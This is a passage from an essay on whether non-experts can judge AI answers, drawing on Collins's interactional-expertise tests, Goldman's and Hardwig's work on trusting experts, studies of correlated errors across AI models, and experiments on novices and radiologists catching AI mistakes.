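One ability that makes this possible is what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, a command of a field gained by talking with its practitioners, without practising it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of peer review, interdisciplinary projects and specialist journalism. Collins adds that managers of technical projects have much the same kind of knowledge. According to Physics World's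 *spot the physicist*, Collins and Evans equate interactional expertise with fluency in the practitioners' language.

Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time, but he couldn't do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that a physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine more physicists then read the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

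This took him a long time. He first interviewed physicists in the field in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to almost every conference and workshop they held, often taking more than half a dozen flights a year, and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner.

In 2015, when he was attending about one meeting a year, Collins ran a larger test to see how much he had lost. Four groups answered eight new questions, and markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it. The highest possible total was 32. The "informed" social scientists knew Collins's work on gravitational waves.

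| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from informed social scientists | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

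The gravitational-wave physicists still rated Collins almost as highly as one another. The social scientists who knew nothing of the field gave everybody about the same marks, and Collins concludes from this that the public is very easy to fool. He later asked two physicists from other specialities to mark the answers, and on average they were little better at telling the groups apart than the uninformed social scientists.

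The results for informed social scientists are the most encouraging for people who want to supervise AI. As a group they answered the questions badly, scoring 17, yet two markers with that background could tell the experts' answers from the rest. This suggests that moderate knowledge of a field may be enough to recognise good answers that one couldn't have given, though two markers are too few to provide more than a hint.

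Collins's own marking shows how such judgement goes out of date. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists lower marks than their colleagues did, partly because he was sure they had wrongly answered a question about building a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason for doing so was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. That had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that small ripples in the ground were the more serious problem, so Collins had raised a false alarm by marking down correct answers.

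Collins also no longer knew many of the people in the field, and experts judge a claim partly by who is making it. When the first detection came in 2015, he knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails about it he had saved. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years before. He could catch up on the physics with a few phone calls, but getting to know a community takes years.

Collins tested only himself, and explaining physics in words is different from finding a mistake in someone's analysis. Still, his results count against the third premise, that people come to know a subject by doing its work, because he learned gravitational-wave physics well enough to judge it without doing any. Similar tests with blind people support the same conclusion. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind, because blind people have spent their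 lives listening to sighted people talk.

The second premise still largely holds. Collins could judge the answers because he knew the subject, and the markers who didn't know it could not. If people can gain that knowledge through conversation, an AI that will discuss loans or gravitational waves at any hour might help them gain it faster. But a novice who learns only from the AI will be checking its answers against ideas that also came from it, whereas Collins learned from people who argued with one another.

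### What a course in supervising could teach

Few people will have ten years of conference experience before they use a chatbot, so if everyone is to supervise AI, the skill must have parts that schools can teach. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), whose copyright Dakan and Feller share with Anthropic, divides it into four competencies.

Delegation means setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI. A borrower might ask the AI to compare costs but decide for themselves whether to borrow. Description means explaining a goal well enough to get useful work from the AI. Asking "Which loan costs less in total, including fees, if I keep each one to the end?" leaves less room for error than asking "Which loan is better?"

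Discernment means accurately assessing how useful the AI's output and behaviour are. Diligence means taking responsibility for what one does with AI and how one does it. For instance, a borrower who passes the AI's advice on to a sister should answer for it if it is wrong.

The dispute is about discernment, and defining it as accurate assessment doesn't explain how to acquire it. But Dakan and Feller call the competencies interconnected, and good description makes discernment easier. A borrower who asks an AI for every payment and the total gets numbers to check by multiplying, while one who asks which loan is better may get only a paragraph of advice. Discernment can also come too late. Dakan and Feller list setting up an AI to perform future tasks independently as one way of using it, and a borrower who lets an AI apply for loans that way has to decide beforehand what it may sign.

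The education consultant Tim Dasey argues in *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking* (2026) that most courses teach little except discernment, so they prepare people to receive what an AI produces but not to direct it. He calls the neglected part "critical doing". It includes breaking a goal into pieces, choosing which to give to the AI, deciding what success would look like, and redirecting the work as it proceeds. It also includes deciding to leave AI out. For example, a teacher thinking of having an AI draft messages to parents should consider what the messages are for and what would be lost.

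Dasey expects this part of the job to matter more as AI improves, because AI is taking over much of the checking. He still checks citations himself, but says he no longer finds many invented ones. That fits the evidence that AI does best on tasks where success is easy to test. A whole course on spotting fake references may prepare students for a problem that has mostly gone away.

However, directing an AI still involves judging what it produces. Dasey's own account of directing includes knowing when an AI's proposal is "technically correct but fundamentally wrong for the situation", which is an open-ended check. The catch of 100 tonnes from the lake was wrong in this way. A director would have got a better answer by asking for a catch that would be safe even if the growth rate estimate was wrong, but would have needed to know that such estimates are often inaccurate.

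Dasey thinks people develop judgement through varied experience, feedback and decisions with real consequences, not from worksheets. This is close to the third premise, except that the experience could come from directing AI and seeing what happens instead of from doing the work by hand. A shopkeeper who has an AI plan the week's orders will find out by Saturday what ran out, but someone who asks an AI which career to choose gets very little feedback, and only years later.

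*If AI Writes the Code, What Is Left to Learn?*, a 2026 article by a professor at Boston University's business school, describes what such teaching might look like. During a lecture on databases, a student had an AI produce a data model, a plan for organising an online shop's records. Students normally spend weeks learning to draw these plans. The AI's plan looked good, but none of the students could tell whether it was correct.

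The professor rebuilt the course around two skills. Students learn to frame a problem, which means making a question precise enough to answer, and to interpret the result, which means working out what question it answers and what it assumes. Suppose a company wants to know which customer brought in the most revenue in November. Customer A ordered £900 of goods on 28 November, and they arrived on 3 December. Customer B ordered £700 of goods on 10 November, and they arrived two days later. A query that counts orders by purchase date ranks A first, and one that uses delivery date ranks B first. Both run without errors, so running them doesn't show which one the company needed.

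In the new course, students settle questions like this before anyone writes a query. They may then use AI to write it, but they have to explain what the query computes and what assumptions it relies on. Each part of the course opens with AI output that contains subtle mistakes. The professor thinks AI can't do framing and interpretation, which is too strong. When asked, AI can list several meanings of "revenue", though it can't determine which one the company means unless someone specifies it.

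The professor also concedes that students who have never written a query have real trouble evaluating one, so the course still makes them write some. The article compares students with this practice to concert-goers who once studied an instrument and hear more in a performance than others do, though they could never have given it. On this view, students need enough practice to know what good work looks like, which is probably less than Osano's rule of constructing before delegating would require. As evidence, the professor offers livelier class discussions than in any earlier year, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the students got better at finding mistakes.

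An article in OpenAI's education newsletter about VERIFY, a classroom routine for questioning AI output, prompted a similar argument. One reader objected that younger pupils can't analyse AI well enough to benefit, and wanted schools to "teach them how to think and write first". The routine's author, Marina Jovic, replied that she had tried it in a university research-writing course, with students who had already passed two English courses, and had never claimed it would work in schools. Neither her pilot nor the database course tested people who had learned only to supervise AI.

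### The two loans again

Suppose a borrower has had this kind of training but knows nothing about loans. The AI recommends the 5% loan because its rate is lower. The borrower asks what would change that answer. A good reply would include how long each loan lasts, any fees, and whether the lender allows early repayment, so the borrower would learn about these factors without having to think of them first.

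The AI might leave out the length of the loans, so the borrower also asks for each loan's total cost, monthly payment and number of payments. Like the factors of a number, the payment figures let the borrower check the total by multiplying. The borrower does this with the payments in the lenders' own quotes and finds that the 5% loan costs £371 more. Even if the first question had produced nothing useful, the numbers of payments, 36 and 60, would have shown that the loans differ in length.

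Asking what would change the answer can also reveal a better option, even when the answer was right. If the three-year loan has a £400 arrangement fee, it becomes the more expensive of the two by about £29. If the other lender allows overpayments without a charge, and the borrower can afford about £300 a month, paying £299.71 a month would clear the 5% loan in three years. That would cost about £10,790 in total, which is £162 less than the 6% loan. The borrower can't work out the £299.71, but can ask the lender to confirm it.

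The method helps less with the question of whether to borrow at all. Suppose the loan is for a car that the borrower needs to take a better-paid job in another town. Asked what would change its advice, the AI might mention the rise in pay, the cost of running the car, the borrower's savings, and job security. The borrower can check some of these, such as the salary, which is in the offer letter. If they were out of work for three months, they would need £912.66 to cover the payments on the three-year loan, and a bank statement shows whether they have that much.

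But the borrower can't demand a total at the end. They have to guess how long the job will last and weigh the extra pay against longer days and smaller savings. They also can't tell whether the AI's list is complete. A first-time borrower might not ask what happens if the car breaks down before it is paid off, though someone who has been in debt before might.

Asking for a proof doesn't help someone who can't judge its assumptions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't check the proof because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are right. A commenter adds the example of a customer who orders an app with only a vague idea of what it should do. Even after a long discussion, the customer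 may be sure that the programmer's design is wrong but not know what to ask for.

The borrower can sometimes answer a smaller question instead. They could hire a car for a week and drive to the other town each morning to find out whether the commute is bearable, though they still wouldn't know whether the job will last.

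## The case that trust can rest on track records and institutions

A borrower who can work out every loan payment still takes a lot on trust, such as the lender's figures and the law that makes the contract binding. Some philosophers think this is normal, and that people can rely well on answers they can't judge if they have good reason to think the source is reliable. If these philosophers are right, the first premise of the case against outsourcing judgement is false, and users don't need to know the subject or learn to question the AI, because other people can find out how far to trust it.

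### Believing what one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts with beliefs he holds without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argues that a patient has good reason to believe a doctor's explanation of an irregular heartbeat if the patient has good reason to think the doctor has looked into it properly. This holds even though the patient hasn't seen the evidence and might not understand it. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. He adds that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. In his view, a layperson can raise an objection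 but should let the expert judge it, even if the layperson still thinks it is a good one afterwards.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Their teams measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig sets two limits on trust that matter for AI. First, a chain of people trusting one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When a chatbot compares two loans, there may be no such person, so the user has to rely on the AI's track record instead. Second, Hardwig concedes that when experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and should suspend belief if possible.

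### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about disagreements between experts. He traces the problem to Socrates' question about recognising a doctor, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose between two experts: their arguments, their interests, other people's appraisals of them, their track records, and whether further experts agree with them. He was writing about human experts, and some of these kinds of evidence work much better for AI than others.

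Novices usually can't assess an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from a debate between experts. If one expert answers every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a poor sign of expertise, since a practised debater can give them too.

An AI is always quick and fluent, so people can tell very little from its manner about whether it is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored written answers from 15 AI models for how directly they addressed the question and how well they matched an expert's answer. Models that gave more direct answers tended to score lower on correctness. The relationship was loose (a rank correlation of −0.46), but the model with the most direct answers came twelfth for correctness.

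People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field may do best to ignore persuasive ones. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls finding Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks convinced him just as well of theories that contradicted Velikovsky's. Since being convinced was no guide to the truth in that field, he stuck with the mainstream view. He could do so because historians have one, but there is no mainstream view on whether a particular borrower should take out a loan.

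Novices can often find out who paid for a piece of research, which helps them judge whether it is biased. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI has no financial interest of its own, but the company that runs it has products to sell, and a borrower has reason to be wary of loan advice from a chatbot on a lender's website. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is harder to detect, because asking more of its members won't reveal it. AI models may share biases like this because they have learned from much the same text.

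**Appraisals.** People have degrees and licences, and AI models have test scores. In the Colombian study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, which would be a good result for a law student. But no model's written answers scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. That doesn't mean that most of them were wrong, because the score also drops when an answer leaves out something the expert included. The citations were clearly bad, though: about half pointed to the wrong legal provision or to one that doesn't exist. (The models had no internet access, which many chatbots now have.)

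The multiple-choice test still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the written test. So a multiple-choice score is useful for choosing between AIs, but it can badly mislead people about how far to trust the one that scores highest.

Using an AI as the examiner adds another problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that AI graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They also underrate more accurate models.

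Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust them. He argues that novices can use this evidence without being experts themselves, because anyone can eventually check many claims that only an expert can assess at first. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a car owner can't say which repair will work but can see afterwards whether the car runs. An expert who repeatedly picks the right answer from many possible ones is probably not guessing.

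An AI's track record is easier to measure than a person's. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, but an evaluator can put the same thousand questions to every AI on the market. This only works for questions whose answers eventually become clear, which includes what a loan will total but mostly excludes whether taking it was wise. Track records are therefore easiest to produce where a bounded check already existed, though they save users from having to run it.

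### What it means when two AIs agree

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence is agreement. The easiest test for a user is to ask a second AI, and how useful that is depends almost entirely on whether the two AIs make the same mistakes.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same opinion from a follower adds nothing, and neither does hearing it from a thousand of them. What matters is whether the second source is likelier to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong:

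$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first is wrong})}$$

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. If a second AI is just as accurate and its errors are independent, it agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 10% of the time when the first is wrong. Agreement is therefore nine times as likely when the first is right, so it raises the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. A guru's follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

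Over 100 questions, the possibilities look like this:

| Errors of the first AI that the second repeats | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 (independent) | 81 | 1 | 18 | 98.8% |
| Half | 85 | 5 | 10 | 94.4% |
| All | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |

A user can also treat disagreement between two AIs as a warning. If their errors are independent, the second AI disagrees with nine of the first one's ten mistakes, a hit rate of 90%. If the second repeats half of the mistakes, the hit rate drops to 50%, and if it repeats them all, the user never gets a warning.

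### How far AI models share their errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If both have the same error rate $e$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, it reduces to

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, this comes to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. The "half" row of the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

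Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. If the two 90% AIs' errors were correlated to that degree, an answer they agreed on would be right 96.2% of the time. This is better than 90%, but the share of wrong answers is about three times what it would be if their errors were independent.

Picking the second AI from a different family of models hardly helps. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. For the two 90% AIs, that difference would raise confidence in an answer they agree on from 95.2% to 96.1%. In the study, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. A different method of reading the verdicts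 reversed that order. Each model's accuracy mattered more than who had made it.

The benefit of adding more models shrinks quickly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Voting also failed to beat the best model on Colombian law, where all 15 models together got 84.3% and the best alone got 90.5%. Fifteen models with the same average accuracy and independent errors would have got about 98%.

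These studies used many older models, and better ones may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have got those right.

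Asking the same AI again is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to hard science questions, each asked fifty times. On most questions at least 80% of its answers were the same, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but repeating a question still can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

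Human experts share errors too, so it is unfair to expect AI models' errors to be independent. On Kohli's sentences, the AI panel scored 2.2 and human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger gap in forecasting, with a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, against 0.1 to 0.3 among people. That comparison is less reliable, because Spiro took the human figure from earlier research and calculated errors by subtracting outcomes from forecasts, which makes cautious forecasters look alike. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

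### When to defer to an AI

Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, think people should let a reliable authority's judgement replace their own reasons entirely. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers whether this holds for AI.

A user can get more answers right by always deferring to a more accurate AI than by giving some weight to their own opinion. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes/no questions and a user on 70, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of those. The user gets 90 right by always following the AI, but 80 by tossing a coin whenever they disagree.

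Lange objects that an authority may have missed something the user knows. People can also defer to a bad source for so long that they can no longer see that it is bad. And a user who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained answer has no reasons left. Lange thinks all this is worse with AI, partly because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. That last claim is too strong for chatbots, which readily express doubt, though not necessarily about the answers they get wrong.

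Lange's alternative is to treat the AI's answer as a strong reason to be weighed alongside the user's own. By default, the user defers. There are four situations in which they should hold back:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the AI probably didn't consider.

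Overriding the AI helps only if the user can tell the 7 disagreements in which they were right from the 27 in which they weren't. The fourth condition is the most promising. A borrower who has heard that his employer is about to close knows something that the AI doesn't, and needs no financial training to see that it matters. The first two depend on somebody having tested the AI and published the results. The third helps less if the second opinion comes from an AI that makes the same mistakes.

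Lange also claims that this kind of deference keeps experts from losing their skills, because watching for reasons to override the AI keeps them involved and learning. But this describes what experts ought to do and gives no evidence that they will do it. If the AI is nearly always right, they will rarely find a reason to override it, so they will get little practice at recognising one. The account also addresses deskilling but not never-skilling, since it starts with people who already have expertise and doesn't explain how a student who has deferred to AI from the beginning would acquire it.

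Lange concludes that few AI systems qualify for this sort of deference and that some medical imaging tools come closest. AI has become more accurate since 2025, but Lange also requires ongoing reliability checks and ways for users to notice problems, which better models alone don't provide.

### Who produces the record

Compiling a track record takes people who know the right answers. For the Colombian test, law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,084 questions. Three specialist lawyers and a legal assistant reviewed them, dropped 42, and edited 93% of the rest at least once. A faulty question still remained. One of its answer options read "thirty percent (10%)", and 14 of the 15 models got the question wrong according to the answer key. Some of the problems that defeated all of Chen's models may have had wrong answer keys, since a wrong key causes correct answers to be counted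 as mistakes.

The more reliable an AI is claimed to be, the longer the record needed to confirm it. To be 95% confident that an AI errs less than once in 1,000 answers, an evaluator has to see about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Experts have to supply the correct answers or check the AI's, unless a program can check them or later events show whether they were right. So even if most users can do without subject knowledge, society still needs some experts.

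Records also lag behind the models people use. Manrique and colleagues published their results in October 2026 on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. A month later, METR reported on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A newer model is usually better, but users can't assume it is better at everything. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate on the science questions than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, though its answers were more consistent.

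The lag is easier to fix for AI than for people. Once the questions exist, testing another model is cheap, and Chen spent only about $270 on all the experiments in the paper. However, old questions become less informative if their answers are in a model's training data, and legal questions go out of date when the law changes.

### How deference spreads mistakes

Suppose ten friends advise a borrower to take the 5% loan, and all ten got the idea from the same AI. The borrower has only one opinion, though it looks like ten. If some of the friends repeat the advice online, another AI may find it and repeat it too, and the mistake will look better supported each time. Everybody could identify the followers of Goldman's guru, but friends who repeat an AI's advice may not mention where it came from.

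Opinions adopted without the reasons for them are also hard to update. A borrower who knows only that the AI recommended the three-year loan can't tell that a £400 arrangement fee would make it the more expensive one, while somebody who knows why the AI recommended it can add the fee and change their mind.

Shared mistakes can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones, because a job applicant whom many firms' AI models wrongly rank low has few other places to go. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good human recruiters would have rejected them too, so the simulation doesn't show how many missed out because of a shared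 error.

There is less evidence that AI errors have spread into human opinion. Spiro followed 179 questions on a forecasting site before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found no significant shift in human forecasts towards those of AI models after accounting for the true outcomes. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

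### What is left for the user

On this view, a borrower can rely on an AI without understanding loan formulas, but she has to find out whether anyone independent has tested it on questions like hers, tell it about her circumstances, and treat a second AI's agreement as modest support. She also has to notice when her question changes from which loan costs less to which is better for her, and that takes some of the knowledge that deferring to the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

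*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper on Goldman's question, questions whether novices can reliably settle conflicts between experts, even by judging the experts' reliability. If that is right, novices have to rely more on institutions. For example, a rule that makes lenders print the total cost of each loan protects borrowers who would never have thought to ask for it.

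Airline passengers don't need to understand how planes work because licensing authorities test pilots and investigators study crashes. Advice about borrowing has no equivalent of a crash investigation. Someone who regrets a loan five years later may not remember that an AI recommended it, and nobody adds the case to the AI's record.

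## Whether people without subject knowledge catch AI errors

There are two reasons the borrower could have missed the mistake in the AI's advice to take the 5% loan. He may not know that a loan's length affects its cost, so he could study the answer at length and see nothing wrong. Or he may know this but not have checked the answer, because it sounded right and he had other things to do.

People who don't know a subject may miss AI errors because they can't recognise them or because they mostly don't look for them. If they can't recognise errors, they have to learn the subject or rely on somebody who has. If they mostly don't look, experts will miss errors too, and a warning or a reward might help novices a great deal. Experimenters can separate the two explanations, at least roughly, by giving people strong reasons to look and counting the errors they still miss.

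### Students judging proofs

In an experiment from before chatbots, the same people failed in both ways. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates about a month into a course on writing proofs. Each student read four short arguments for the theorem that if $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, then so is $n$. Students from an earlier year had written the arguments for a take-home test, and only one is a valid proof.

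One of the invalid arguments begins correctly, with the assumption that $n^2$ is a multiple of 3. Its next line is $n = 3m$ for some whole number $m$. That means $n$ is a multiple of 3, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The algebra that follows, $n^2 = 9m^2 = 3(3m^2)$, is correct but supports only the reverse of the theorem. On first reading, two of the eight students rejected this argument, four accepted it and two were unsure. One student liked it and said she could "see it better than the rest". The students mostly checked details such as notation and algebra, but this argument's main fault is in its structure.

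Across all four arguments, 15 of the students' 32 first judgements were right (47%), and 26 were right by the end of the interview (81%). On the three invalid arguments alone, the share that were right rose from 42% to 75%. No student rejected the valid proof at either point, though three were unsure about it at first.

In between, the interviewer asked the students to explain their answers, and they reread all four arguments. The interviewer never told them which arguments were valid. One student accepted the argument above, but when she tried to explain it, she went silent for 30 seconds and then said it wasn't a proof. In some sense she had been able to see the fault all along, but she hadn't looked in the right place.

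Looking harder accounts for only part of the improvement. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, answered general questions about how proofs work. At the end, the students could no longer answer "unsure", as they had nine times at first. Guessing on those nine would have produced four or five of the 11 additional correct answers.

Only two of the eight students proved the theorem at the start of the interview. The other six got at least 18 of their 24 final judgements right, even if the first two judged every argument correctly. So people can often judge a proof they couldn't have written, if they know something about proofs and somebody keeps them thinking. But one student spent 15 minutes on the argument with the most errors and still accepted it.

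### Novices with every reason to look

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tried to rule out inattention as the reason people miss AI errors. They recruited ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science, and showed them eight analyses of a television company's sales. An AI model, Llama 3.1, had written and run the code, and the participants read a plain-language explanation of what it had done. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

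No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and each of them missed some of the serious ones. Five noticed that the AI had tried only $1,000 when asked what the company would gain by choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200. In another analysis, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales. When the AI looked for ways to maximise sales, it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected.

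Spotting these flaws requires no statistics, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the result. Like Willingham's subjects with the tumour problem, the participants seem to have had the idea they needed but not thought to use it. In a second survey, Virk and Liu set out the AI's explanation in separate steps, and eight of nine people caught the mistake about the single price. When they also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. These groups are very small, and the study included no data scientists for comparison. Every analysis contained a flaw, so the study can't give a false-alarm rate. Some participants did raise mistaken objections, including one who wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it.

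Learners did even worse in a larger experiment by Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. They built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the figures. The 177 participants could use an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants got a small bonus for using it. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their accuracy on practice problems where they met an error was 25% to 30%, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but such a large difference in accuracy suggests that most didn't notice.

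The textbook presumably contained what participants needed, but some told the researchers that they checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for people who know a fair amount, but beginners rarely notice a conflict, so they rarely check. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. A follow-up paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier research attributing such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains.

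Being unable to see an error and not looking for it are related, because knowing a subject lets people recognise an error and also gives them the feeling that something is wrong, which often makes them look.

An automated test can replace that feeling. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a program in ordinary language and an AI wrote it. If the program worked, the system had the AI add a small bug before the student saw the code. For example, a loop in a program that sorts part of a list might start from the wrong position. The system then ran the code against hidden tests and showed the student any that failed.

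Asking the AI again would usually produce another bug, so the students generally had to repair the code themselves. Pădurean and colleagues found that students edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own description, and their next attempt succeeded more often. The study doesn't measure how often students notice errors themselves, because the tests revealed the bugs. The results suggest that beginners can repair some AI errors once a limited check shows that one exists. However, these students already knew some programming, and the course had warned them to expect mistakes.

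### Novices and experts on the same errors

None of these studies had an expert group, so they can't show how much subject knowledge would have helped. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest comparison, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

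| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers got more than twice as many cases right as the least experienced, but they still got more than half wrong.

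The table also gives an approximate false-alarm rate. A reader who gave a wrong rating after a right suggestion must have departed from it, which happened about 20% of the time in the inexperienced group and 18% in the very experienced one. Experience therefore helped readers reject wrong suggestions without making them reject more of the right ones. In the inexperienced group, readers abandoned right suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. (They may have rejected some other wrong suggestions and then chosen a different wrong rating, so their true hit rate could be higher than 19.8%.)

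Every participant was a radiologist, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about patients. The table also doesn't show how well the readers would have done without the AI. Some of the inexperienced ones may have been able to read those mammograms correctly but trusted the AI's suggestion instead.

Other comparisons point the same way, with less detail. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than their seniors do, and that users defer more when an output is harder to verify. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking a test with an AI assistant, reports that experts were more likely to recognise and ignore its made-up answers. Experts mainly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, while novices used it to find out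 what to think, often pasting in the exam question almost word for word, so they had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) found that people who knew a topic noticed the quality of the reasoning in what they read, while others responded mainly to the conclusions.

But experts aren't always good at catching AI errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that scores videos of teaching, and planted errors in its scores. Experts caught 44% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. Recognising a problem seldom led them to revise their own ratings, which they did for 21% of the wrong scores and 17% of the right ones. Scoring a lesson is close to an open-ended check, and the 44% catch rate suggests that subject knowledge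 may be necessary for such checks but is far from sufficient.

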